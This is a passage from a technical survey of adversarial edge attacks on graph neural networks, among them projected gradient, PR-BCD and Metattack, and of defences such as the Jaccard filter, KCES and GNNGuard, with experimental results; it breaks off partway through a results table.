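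Each iteration moves every $s$ along the gradient of the attack loss. This can push values outside the range or exceed the budget, so the attack then projects them back to the nearest permitted point. Xu and colleagues prove that it can do this by subtracting one number $\mu$ from every value and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. A bisection search finds the $\mu$ at which the sum equals the budget. For example, if the budget is one edge and three candidates have reached 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their sum is 1.7, and $\mu = 0.25$ reduces them to 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Because the candidates share the budget, increasing one value can push weaker ones to 0.

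After the last iteration, the attack treats each $s$ as the probability of flipping that pair. It draws 20 random graphs and keeps the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

On Cora with 5% of edges changed, this attack raised the error of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 22.7% for Metattack and 18.9% for DICE. The comparison favours the projected gradient attack because the GCN was fixed, whereas Metattack chooses edges for a model that will train on them. On retrained models, a version of the attack that updates the model's weights between steps did about as well as Metattack, with errors of 30.8% against 29.6% on Cora and 37.5% against 39.7% on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights may have been suboptimal, which would by itself raise the error. They also used the attack as a defence by training a GCN on graphs that the attack kept altering.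 This reduced the error under attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% with no loss of accuracy on the clean graph.

### PR-BCD: searching random blocks of edges

The projected gradient attack still stores a number for every pair of nodes. For arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, one such table takes 115 GB, whereas a list of the existing edges takes 23 MB. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, removed this obstacle with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which looks at only a random block of pairs at a time:

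1. Draw $b$ pairs at random, with $b$ larger than the budget, and set their values to 0.
2. Take a gradient step on these values only, and project them onto the budget as before.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the weakest half of the block.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the values and sample a discrete graph.

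The attack's memory use, apart from what the GNN needs, grows with the block size $b$, not with the square of the number of nodes. Most node pairs in a large graph never enter the block, but the attack only needs enough harmful edges to fill its budget, not the best ones. On Cora-ML, with 10% of edges changed, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the version that stores every pair reduced it to 66.2%. Block size matters more on larger graphs, though extra rounds there can make up for a small block.

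Geisler and colleagues ran global attacks on a graph of 2.4 million products. Changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a network that ignores edges achieves. These are white-box evasion attacks that also use the true test labels. PR-BCD can also attack single nodes, and Ngo and colleagues included that version in their 2026 benchmark.

### Why cross-entropy spends edges on lost nodes

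A gradient attack cannot maximise the number of errors directly, because that number changes only in jumps. Attackers instead maximise a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. This works well for a single target, but in a global attack it can direct the budget to nodes that the model already misclassifies.

Suppose there are two classes and the attacker has one edge left. The attacker can use it to lower the pre-softmax margin $m$ of any one of three nodes by 0.5. The last three columns show how much each loss would rise.

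| Node | p | Margin before → after | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | 0.05 | −2.94 → −3.44 | **0.48** | 0 | 0.003 |
| Barely right | 0.55 | 0.20 → −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | **0.49** |
| Confidently right | 0.95 | 2.94 → 2.44 | 0.03 | **0.50** | 0.009 |

Only the edge at the barely correct node would cause a new error. Cross-entropy favours the node that is already wrong, because $-\log p$ keeps growing as $p$ approaches zero. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $\min(-m, 0)$, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, is zero for misclassified nodes, but it rises by the same amount for a given reduction in any positive margin. It therefore favours the confident node, whose label does not change.

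Geisler and colleagues propose the tanh margin loss, $-\tanh(m)$. It is steepest at $m = 0$ and flattens in both directions, so it directs the attack to nodes near the decision boundary. They also tried cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes, which works well in greedy attacks but is unstable in projected gradient attacks. Once a node is misclassified, it stops contributing to the gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from the values of the edges that flipped it. Those edges weaken until the node flips back. The tanh margin loss still has a small slope beyond the boundary, which pushes the node further past it and makes it less likely to flip back.

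A projected gradient attack that changed 10% of Cora-ML's edges reduced a GCN's accuracy to 72.0% when it used a cross-entropy loss and to 66.2% when it used the tanh margin loss. But when Geisler and colleagues transferred the edge changes to three defences with median-like aggregation, those chosen with cross-entropy did slightly more damage.

The argument is also weaker for poisoning, where an edge at a misclassified node can still distort what the model learns. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) reports stronger poisoning attacks from an objective that ignores the model's confidence in each node. But Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* (2023) that restricting Metattack's cross-entropy to correctly classified nodes made it weaker on Cora,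 where accuracy after 10% changes was 74.4%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary loss.

### Where the edges land

Li and colleagues also counted where the attacks place their edges. They trained on 10% of the nodes in Cora and Citeseer, so random changes would have both ends outside the training set about 81% of the time. The table shows the counts at a budget of 5%.

| Attack | Both ends in training set | One end | Neither end |
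|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 13 | 238 | 2 |
| Projected gradient, Cora | 70 | 172 | 3 |
| PR-BCD, Citeseer | 0 | 15 | 168 |

On average, Metattack changed about one link per training node but only a tenth of a link per other node. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported that, at an overall budget of 20%, Metattack made more changes among the training nodes than there were original edges between them. Li and colleagues found that where an attack makes its changes depends largely on which nodes its loss covers. The projected gradient attack concentrates on training nodes when it uses the loss on the labelled nodes, whereas PR-BCD uses the loss on the unlabelled nodes and places its edges there. Meta-Self also uses the loss on the unlabelled nodes, but its meta-gradient passes through the training run, which depends on the labelled ones.

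Li and colleagues explain the pattern as a shift between two data distributions. For each node they average the features of the node and its neighbours, written $\tilde x$, and define the shift as

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x \mid y = c)\,\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x \mid y = c)\big)$$

where $C$ is the set of classes and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A classifier trained on one distribution does badly on the other if they differ enough. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed number of cross-class edges inserted among the training nodes causes a larger shift when the training set is smaller. The proof assumes two classes, normally distributed features and the same number of links at every node.

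This view helps explain why DICE is weak. It spreads its edges so thinly that each node changes little, and it moves training and test nodes in the same direction. In the toy graph, a test node with the same three inserted links as t would also have an average of −1/6. Multiplying this by the learned weight of −0.017 gives a positive number, so the model would correctly label the node A.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes one-way. The attack did more damage than the original when messages flowed only into the training nodes, and much less when they flowed only into the test nodes.

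As the training set grows, Metattack's edges spread out, and with 90% of Cora's nodes in the training set they concentrate on the test nodes. With that split and a 10% budget, Metattack reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 79.4%, whereas the projected gradient attack, which still concentrated on training nodes, reduced it only to 93.5%. Much of Metattack's strength comes from the meta-gradient. With 10% of nodes used for training, Meta-Self reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 71.6%, but a version with fixed surrogate weights reduced it only to 82.8%.

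*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) treats the concentration around labelled nodes as a bias to correct, while Li and colleagues see it as a strength. This concentration makes the attack depend on knowing which nodes the defender uses for training. An attacker with that knowledge may not need gradients. On Citeseer, Li and colleagues added random cross-class edges around training nodes with few links, using a GCN's predictions where they lacked labels. This did about as much damage as Metattack, and at a 5% budget it took 0.06 seconds, compared with 129 for Metattack.

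## The Jaccard filter: why inserted edges look abnormal in feature space

Zügner and Günnemann found no clear structural difference between Metattack's insertions and ordinary edges, but inserted edges do differ from ordinary ones in the features of the nodes they join. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on single nodes tend to link the target to nodes that share few or none of its words. Their defence compares the features of the two nodes joined by each edge, deletes the edges whose nodes have too little in common, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

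### From learned edge weights to a threshold

Before turning to similarity, Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model might escape an attack if it could adjust the edge weights during training, because the attacker had chosen the edges for a model with fixed weights. They used Nettack to attack the Cora-ML paper that a GCN classified most confidently. A GCN trained on the attacked graph misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When training could also change the edge weights, the GCN classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

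To find out which edges had lost weight, they measured the Jaccard similarity of the two ends, which is the number of words that both papers contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words in only one of them. The formula ignores words that neither paper contains. Otherwise almost any two papers would look alike, since each lacks most of the vocabulary.

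Every edge with a similarity of 0 came from the attack, and training had given most of these edges low weights. This was only one target, but Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern more widely when they plotted the similarities of connected nodes before and after a gradient attack. They used nodes that a GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, and the attack gave these nodes many more neighbours of low similarity.

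Genuine neighbours also have low similarity scores. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links by removing its link to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and adding links to two papers with a similarity of 0. Wu and colleagues describe the removed neighbour as similar to the target, so on this dataset the useful threshold for separating genuine edges from inserted ones is close to zero.

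They concluded that the model did not need to learn the weights, and replaced the learning step with a filter:

1. Compute $J_{uv}$ for every edge in the graph.
2. Delete the edges whose similarity does not exceed a threshold, which was 0 in their experiments.
3. Train the GCN on the remaining graph.

The filter makes one pass over the existing edges and adds no parameters to the model. In unoptimised code it lengthened training by 7.5 seconds on Cora-ML and 3.8 seconds on Citeseer.

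In the toy graph, the target t contains words 1 and 2.

| Neighbour | Words shared with t | Words in either node | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| a2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| b1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| b3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The filter deletes exactly the three inserted edges, and the average at t returns from −1/6 to 7/3. It cannot restore edges that an attacker has deleted. In the sequence that Nettack's greedy search chose, the attacker added edges to b1 and b3 and then removed the edge to a1. The filter would leave t with a2 as its only neighbour, but the average would be 2 and t would stay in class A.

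### Results on attacked nodes

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 targets per dataset, chosen with the same mix of high, low and random margins as in the original Nettack experiment. They used Nettack and three gradient attacks. FGSM and JSMA come from work on images, and IG-JSMA is their own. IG-JSMA averages the gradient over small steps between an absent edge and a complete one, which reduces the error in predicting the edge's effect from a single gradient. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN classified correctly after retraining.

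| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, filter | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| JSMA | 0 | 77.5 | 5.0 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 80.0 |

The filter barely changed average accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages exclude training runs that ended at or below 75% on Cora-ML and 65% on Citeseer.

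Wu and colleagues describe the defence as independent of the attack because all four attacks target similar kinds of edges. But all four were transfer attacks, so the attacker had no reason to avoid connecting dissimilar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues later defeated the filter with attacks designed to account for it.

Even without such an attacker, the filter failed to protect between 17.5% and 40% of the targets, probably because a threshold of 0 keeps any inserted neighbour that shares at least one word with the target. Suppose the attacker of the toy graph finds class B nodes that contain words 2, 4, 5 and 6. Each scores −2 and has a similarity of 0.2 to t. Three of them lower the average to 1/6 and a fourth lowers it to −1/7, so the attacker needs only one more edge to get past the filter. A threshold of 0.25 would remove these edges and still keep a2. On Cora-ML, however, the same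 threshold would delete the genuine neighbour with a similarity of 0.113. GNNGuard, a later defence, reduces the weight of doubtful edges instead of deleting them all.

### Why the attacks choose unlike nodes

The dissimilarity follows from the loss, as does Nettack's tendency to choose neighbours from other classes. In Nettack's linear surrogate, the words of a new neighbour change the target's margin, and the model weights each word by how strongly it favours one class over another. The most damaging neighbour has many words that favour a wrong class and few that favour the right one. A target that the model classifies confidently tends to have mostly words that favour the right class, so the two nodes share few words.

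This holds exactly in the toy graph. Every class A word in a candidate raises its score by 1, so the most damaging candidates contain none. Since t contains only class A words, its similarity to these candidates is 0. A real paper also contains words that do little to identify its subject, and an inserted neighbour may share some of them.

Wu and colleagues also explain why attackers prefer changing edges to changing features. A new edge brings in all the new neighbour's features at once, whereas changing a word affects only one feature, and the target's other neighbours can easily mask the change. In their experiments, attacks that changed only features generally failed to alter the target's predicted class. An attacker who relies on edges leaves the neighbours' features as they are, so the defender can still use those features as evidence.

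### Cross-class edges and dissimilar edges

The case for the filter rests on two claims. One is that harmful edges join nodes of different classes, and the other is that nodes of different classes have unlike features. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues, that an effective change to a homophilous graph reduces homophily, supports only the claim about classes. They model the features of node $v$ as

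$$x_v = p \cdot \text{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{|\mathcal Y|}\cdot \mathbf 1$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y_v)$ is a row with a 1 in the position of $v$'s class and 0 elsewhere, $\mathbf 1$ is a row of ones, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $p$ sets the strength of the class signal. The theorem also requires the nodes around the target to have the same number of links.

In this model, all nodes of one class have identical features, so two nodes differ in features exactly when they differ in class. A similarity filter with the right threshold would therefore make no mistakes. The theorem assumes the link between class and features that the filter depends on, so it cannot be evidence for that link.

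On real data the relationship is only a tendency. If t had another genuine neighbour containing only word 3, that node would belong to class A and score +1, but its similarity to t would be 0, so the filter would delete the edge. The filter would also keep a genuine citation between two papers on different subjects if they shared enough vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clean graphs contain some edges with zero similarity. They found that deleting these edges did little harm and sometimes helped, since averaging over very different neighbours can blur a node's representation. Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the Jaccard filter lowered a GCN's accuracy on the clean Cora graph from 83.7% to 82.7% but raised it slightly on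 Citeseer and Pubmed.

An unusual edge may also be harmless. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, added random edges to Cora and Citeseer, and two simple anomaly detectors flagged them as suspicious even though they weren't chosen to mislead a model. Deleting harmless edges matters little to a defender who only wants accurate predictions, but mistaking them for an attack matters more to a platform that plans to suspend the accounts behind them.

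The claim about classes can fail on heterophilous graphs. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target and the new neighbour both have many links, an effective attack may have to *increase* homophily. In a graph with five classes, if the target has 10 links, the new neighbour must have at least seven for the result to apply. If the neighbour has 20, the result applies when fewer than 8.4% of each node's neighbours share its class. A similarity filter would then tend to keep the attacker's edge and delete useful ones. But on the patent network, where only 13% of edges join nodes of the same class, Nettack selected neighbours with few links and so did not attack this way.

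A defence can also use the claim about classes without relying on similarity. If inserted neighbours pull the average towards another class, the model can give more weight to the node's own features, which an edge attack does not change. Zhu and colleagues prove that this reduces the damage in their linear model. In the toy graph, suppose the model weights t's own score and the average of its neighbours equally. After the three insertions the result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.7, so t stays in class A. An attacker would need ten neighbours that score −3 to flip it.

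GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, similarly keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues attacked it with Nettack on Cora, allowing as many changes as each target had links. After retraining, GraphSAGE still misclassified most of the targets, but it classified 36.7% correctly, compared with 18.3% for a GCN. The two models were about equally accurate on the clean graph.

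### How much depends on the features

If the filter works only as well as the features separate the classes, better features should help. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) replaced the usual word features with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. They tried eight ways of producing the embeddings and used only grey-box attacks.

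For each kind of feature, Ma and colleagues measured the share of a node's nearest neighbours in feature space that have the same label as the node, whether or not they are linked to it. This tests almost directly whether similar features indicate the same class. The table compares that share on Pubmed with the accuracy of a GCN after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Features | Nearest neighbours with same label | Accuracy after attack | Relative drop |
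|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 75.7% | 74.1% | 14.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 76.2% | 73.1% | 16.9% |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 82.7% | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| TAPE | 91.8% | 84.9% | 8.8% |
| E5-Large | 93.4% | 84.7% | 9.0% |

Using a language model's embeddings as node features does not automatically make a GCN more robust. Embeddings from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 separated the classes hardly better than word frequencies did, and the GCN that used them was slightly less accurate under attack. With Linq-Embed-Mistral, accuracy under attack was higher only because it was already higher without the attack. The relative drop in accuracy shrank clearly only for features whose nearest neighbours shared a label more than 90% of the time. TAPE, which adds explanations written by GPT-3.5 to the original texts, and E5-Large both use smaller language models fine-tuned on the dataset, so their embeddings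 contain much of the class information before the GCN does any averaging.

Targeted attacks gave a similar result. Ma and colleagues ran Nettack with up to five changes per target against papers with more than ten links. On Cora, a GCN with word features classified 58.2% of the targets correctly, compared with 67.6% for the best embeddings. The advantage persisted on a citation network of papers from 2023 or later, where a GCN under Metattack reached 71.3% with TAPE and 51.0% with the older features. The language models are unlikely to have seen most of those papers, which makes it less likely that the advantage came from their having read the well-known datasets during training.

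Ma and colleagues also built a filter from the embeddings. Jaccard similarity applies to zeros and ones, so they used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. They deleted edges whose similarity was below a threshold. With TAPE features on Pubmed, the filter raised accuracy under Metattack from 84.9% to 94.2%, higher than the 93.1% on the clean graph. On the network of recent papers, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.9%, also just above the accuracy on the clean graph. On Cora, accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.9%.

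Results above the clean accuracy suggest that the filter removed genuine links that had been misleading the GCN. This is plausible because fine-tuned embeddings tend to group papers by class, so filtering on them comes close to deleting every link between papers that the language model would classify differently. Ma and colleagues did not run the same cosine filter on word features, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the embeddings. They also note that the result depends on the threshold and that more homophilous datasets typically need a lower one.

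A model that relies more heavily on text is also more exposed to attacks on text. Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with an attack that paraphrases sentences. On Pubmed, the paraphrasing lowered accuracy by a further 7.6 percentage points with E5-Large, to 77.1%, but by only 0.7 points for the GCN with word frequencies. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark of models that classify graphs they have not trained on, shows the same trade-off more sharply. Attacks on edges reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by 18.4% for GNN predictors but by only 3.1% and 2.5% for two kinds of language-model classifier. Attacks on text reduced it by 8.3% for the GNN predictors and by 21.2% and 20.3% for the language-model classifiers.

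### Filters that look beyond the two ends

The Jaccard filter checks each edge separately, using features that an edge attacker cannot change. A detector that also uses the surrounding graph has more information, but some of it comes from the attacker's edges. Xu and colleagues observed this with a link predictor, which estimates whether two nodes should be connected. A single link from a paper to one in another class looks suspicious, but if the attacker adds several links to that class, each makes the others look normal.

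The EDoG paper measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious edge as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For direct attacks on Cora, one detector, a link predictor, scored 0.83 when the target had at most five links, but 0.32 when it had more than 15 and the attacker could add correspondingly more edges. A second detector, which looked for edges surrounded by an unusual mixture of predicted classes, scored 0.43 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. EDoG therefore combines several detectors according to the degrees of the two nodes that an edge connects.

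Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector and used only the quarter of possible edges that looked least suspicious. On Cora, the success rate of single-edge attacks fell from 47.5% to 7.0%. However, this attacker scored the edges once, on the clean graph, and did not search for combinations of edges that would look normal together.

Jia and colleagues' method, kernel-complexity edge sanitization (KCES), scores an edge by how much its removal would change a measure of the whole graph. It does not compare the original features of the two ends, but it still uses features:

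1. Average each node's features over its neighbourhood, as a GCN layer does, and scale every result $\tilde x_i$ to length 1.
2. Group the nodes into clusters by these averages, and use the cluster numbers as provisional labels $\hat y$.
3. Build a table $H$ of similarities between the averages, with $H_{ij} = \tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j\,(\pi - \arccos(\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j))/2\pi$.
4. Compute the graph kernel complexity, $\text{GKC} = 2\,\hat y^\top H^{-1}\hat y / N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes.
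5. Score each edge by the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed, and delete the edges with the highest scores.

GKC is high when nodes with similar averages have different labels, which makes the labels hard to learn. For example, two nodes labelled +1 and −1 with orthogonal averages have a GKC of 4. If an edge makes the averages more alike, so that $\tilde x_1^\top \tilde x_2 = 0.5$, GKC rises to 6. If both nodes had the label +1, the same edge would lower GKC from 4 to 3. An edge's score is the size of this change, regardless of direction, so the harmful edge scores 2 and the helpful one scores 1. A helpful edge with a large effect can therefore also be deleted.

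Jia and colleagues derive the score from an upper bound on a GNN's test error, but the bound does not justify deleting high-scoring edges. It limits the error after removing edge $(i,j)$ to

$$\sqrt{\text{GKC}} + \sqrt{KC(i,j)} + \epsilon_N$$

where $KC(i,j)$ is the edge's score and $\epsilon_N$ shrinks as the graph grows. A higher score makes this guarantee weaker, so the bound alone would favour removing edges with low scores. The support for the method is experimental. On Cora and Pubmed after Metattack, deleting high-scoring edges preserved or improved accuracy, deleting low-scoring edges reduced it substantially, and random deletion fell between the two.

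The main comparison covers a wider range of attacks than Wu and colleagues used, including attacks on the whole graph. The next table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack changed up to 25% of the edges.

| Dataset | GCN, clean graph | GCN, attacked | Jaccard filter, attacked | KCES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7 | 53.1 | 75.3 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 71.9 |
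| Pubmed | 85.7 | 46.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 63.1 | – | 82.7 |

The Jaccard filter recovered most of the lost accuracy on the three citation networks, so dissimilar edges also account for much of Metattack's damage. KCES did better on all three, with its largest lead on Cora. The Jaccard filter does not apply to Polblogs, because the blogs have no features. Researchers usually give each blog a unique feature, which makes the similarity of every linked pair 0, so the filter would delete every edge. KCES can still run because neighbourhood averages overlap even when the original features do not.

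KCES needs a setting for how many edges to delete. Jia and colleagues chose it on validation nodes from values between 10% and 90%, so the method can adapt to the amount of damage, unlike a fixed threshold of 0. The number of clusters had little effect, and accuracy on attacked Cora stayed between 79.9% and 81.3% with 2 to 30 clusters. On Pubmed, scoring the edges and training a GCN took 6.4 seconds, against 3.5 for the Jaccard filter and 2.3 for a GCN alone. KCES also ran on the arXiv citation network, where a PR-BCD attack with a 10% budget reduced its accuracy from 69.3% to 58.6%.

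Jia and colleagues report only limited gains against attacks that change features, and they expect smaller benefits on heterophilous graphs. None of the attacks in their main comparison is designed to keep its edges' scores low. An attacker could try to do this, because each inserted edge changes the averages, clusters and similarity table from which KCES computes every score.

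## GNNGuard: weighting each edge by the similarity of its ends

The Jaccard filter deletes edges once, before training, and leaves the rest at full weight. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead weights each edge by the similarity of its ends, and recomputes the weights in every layer of the network. It changes only how much each message counts, so researchers can add it to most existing GNNs.

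### The weights in one layer

Let $h_u^k$ be the representation with which node $u$ enters layer $k$. In the opening layer, $k = 0$, this is the node's feature row. GNNGuard starts by computing the cosine similarity of the two ends of every edge:

$$s_{uv}^k = \frac{h_u^k \cdot h_v^k}{\|h_u^k\|\,\|h_v^k\|}$$

It then turns the similarities around each node into importance weights that add up to 1:

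$$\alpha_{uv}^k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}^k}\cdot\dfrac{n_u}{n_u + 1} & \text{if } v \neq u \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{n_u + 1} & \text{if } v = u \end{cases}$$

$N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours, excluding $u$ itself, and $n_u$ is the number of those neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is not zero. The case $v = u$ needs its own rule because a node's similarity to itself is always 1, which would usually give it the largest weight in its own average. The rule instead gives the node a weight equal to the average weight of its neighbours with nonzero similarity.

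After the three insertions, the target t in the toy graph has five neighbours, but only a1 and a2 share any words with it, so $n_t = 2$.

| Node | Similarity to t | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | – | 0.333 | +2 |
| a1 | 0.816 | 0.413 | +3 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 0.253 | +2 |
| b1, b2, b3 | 0 | 0 | −3, −2, −3 |

The weighted score at t is +2.41, compared with −1/6 for the undefended model. It is slightly higher than the clean graph's score of 7/3 because a1, which resembles t most, also has the highest score. If t had no similar neighbours, its own weight would be 1 and the model would classify it from its words alone.

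Weighting edges and filtering them give different results when an inserted node has something in common with the target. A class B node with words 2, 4, 5 and 6 has a cosine similarity of 0.354 to t. Four such nodes get past the Jaccard filter and flip t's predicted class, but the attacker needs seven with the weights above.

But the weights are relative, so this protection depends on the target having other neighbours that are more similar to it. If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour gets a weight of 1/2 however low their similarity, as long as the similarity is above zero. The weighting therefore helps low-degree nodes least, although their predictions are already the easiest to flip.

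### Pruning and memory

GNNGuard also removes some edges completely. Each edge has two importance weights, because $\alpha_{uv}$ depends on the other neighbours of $u$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ on those of $v$. The pruning step feeds both numbers into a small learned function:

$$\hat\alpha_{uv}^k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sigma\big([\alpha_{uv}^k, \alpha_{vu}^k]\,W\big) < P_0 \\ \alpha_{uv}^k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

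Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $W$ holds two learned weights. Zhang and Zitnik set the threshold $P_0$ to 0.5.

If pruning removes many edges in one layer, the next layer works on a very different graph, and training can become unstable. This is most likely early on, while the network's weights are still close to their random starting values. GNNGuard therefore carries part of each edge's weight over from the previous layer:

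$$\omega_{uv}^k = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$$

The network multiplies each message by $\omega_{uv}^k$ and then aggregates as usual. It learns a value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, except in the first layer, where $\beta$ is 0 because there is no earlier weight to carry over. With $\beta = 0.5$, an edge that has a weight of 0.4 in one layer and is pruned in the next still has a weight of 0.2. All the experiments used two-layer networks, so weights carried over only once.

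The first layer matters most because it compares the original features, which an edge attacker cannot change. Later layers compare representations that already contain the neighbours' messages. Suppose an undefended layer averaged t with all five neighbours. The result would include words 4, 5 and 6, and its cosine similarity to b1's original words would be 0.74, up from 0. So an inserted edge that gets through the first layer can look more legitimate in the next one.

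### How this differs from learned attention

Some GNNs already give neighbours unequal weights. The best-known design comes from *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), and researchers call the model a GAT. For each edge it computes a score from the two representations, using parameters that it learns along with the rest of the network:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \oplus W h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

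The symbol $\oplus$ means joining two lists end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. Training adjusts $a$ and $W$ to help the model reproduce the known labels.

In a poisoning attack, the inserted edges are already in the training graph, and no label marks them as false. Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks*, argue that attention therefore has no way to learn which edges to distrust. Their solution is to supply the missing labels. They insert edges into clean graphs from a similar field, so that they know which edges are false, and train the attention scores with an additional loss:

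$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}} = -\min\big(\eta,\; \bar e_{\text{genuine}} - \bar e_{\text{inserted}}\big)$$

This rewards the model for scoring genuine edges above inserted ones, until the average scores differ by a margin $\eta$. They then fine-tune the model on the poisoned graph. Zhang and Zitnik object that the method needs several clean graphs from the same field, which a defender may not have.

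GNNGuard replaces the learned score with a fixed assumption that similar nodes are more likely to have a genuine link. An attacker cannot use the training labels to change the cosine similarity between two feature rows, though the labels influence the representations in later layers. GNNGuard's assumption has to suit the graph, whereas attention can in principle learn that dissimilar neighbours are informative.

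Zhang and Zitnik's results support the doubts about attention. After direct Nettack attacks on Cora, an undefended GAT classified 24.5% of the targets correctly and a GCN 25.0%. The GAT was also slightly worse on two of the other three datasets and better only on Citeseer, with 26.5% against 17.5%. With GNNGuard, the GAT's accuracy on Cora rose to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues had observed that training reduced the weights of inserted edges even without a defence, but they reported this for a single target.

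### The released code

The code that Zhang and Zitnik published differs from the algorithm in their paper. The appendix to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes the differences:

- The code sets every cosine similarity below 0.1 to zero.
- It disables the learned pruning step.
- It applies the exponential function to all non-zero weights, after normalising the similarities and adding each node's link to itself.

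It retains the layer memory. The implementation in GRB, a library for testing the robustness of GNNs, uses the same cut-off and exponential, and leaves learned pruning off by default, but has no layer memory.

The exponential maps the normalised weights from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2.72, so no surviving edge at a node can weigh more than 2.72 times as much as another before the GCN applies its degree normalisation. In the toy graph, a1, a2 and t get values of 1.86, 1.46 and 1.40, which is close to an equal average. Class B nodes that share word 2 with t pass the cut-off of 0.1, and if all nodes have the same degree, four of them flip t, as they do without a defence. The released version therefore behaves more like a hard filter with a low threshold than the paper's description suggests.

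That threshold is mild enough to keep the genuine neighbour in Wu and colleagues' example, whose Jaccard similarity of 0.113 implies a cosine similarity of at least 0.20.

The algorithm needs one similarity per edge, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. GRB's code instead computes the similarity of every pair of nodes and then looks up the linked ones, which uses far more memory on a large graph.

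### Tests against three poisoning attacks

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five GNNs: the GCN; the GAT; GIN, which sums messages instead of averaging them; JK-Net, which combines the representations from several layers; and GraphSAINT, which trains on sampled parts of the graph. They tested the models on Cora, Citeseer, a part of the arXiv citation network with 31,971 papers, and a network of 22,552 human proteins in which the task is to predict the diseases that a malfunctioning protein may cause.

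GNNGuard tested its defence against three attacks and retrained the model on the attacked graph each time. The first was Nettack applied directly to the target node, with a budget equal to the target's degree. The second was Nettack applied through five of the target's neighbours, with a budget equal to each neighbour's degree. The third was Metattack with 20% of the edges changed. Each Nettack attack had 40 target nodes, chosen with the same mix of margins as in the original Nettack experiment.

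The comparison includes three earlier defences: the Jaccard filter; GNN-SVD, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation; and Robust GCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution. The next table gives percentage accuracy for the GCN, and each row includes the best result from these three defences.

| Attack | Dataset | No defence | Best earlier defence | GNNGuard |
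|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
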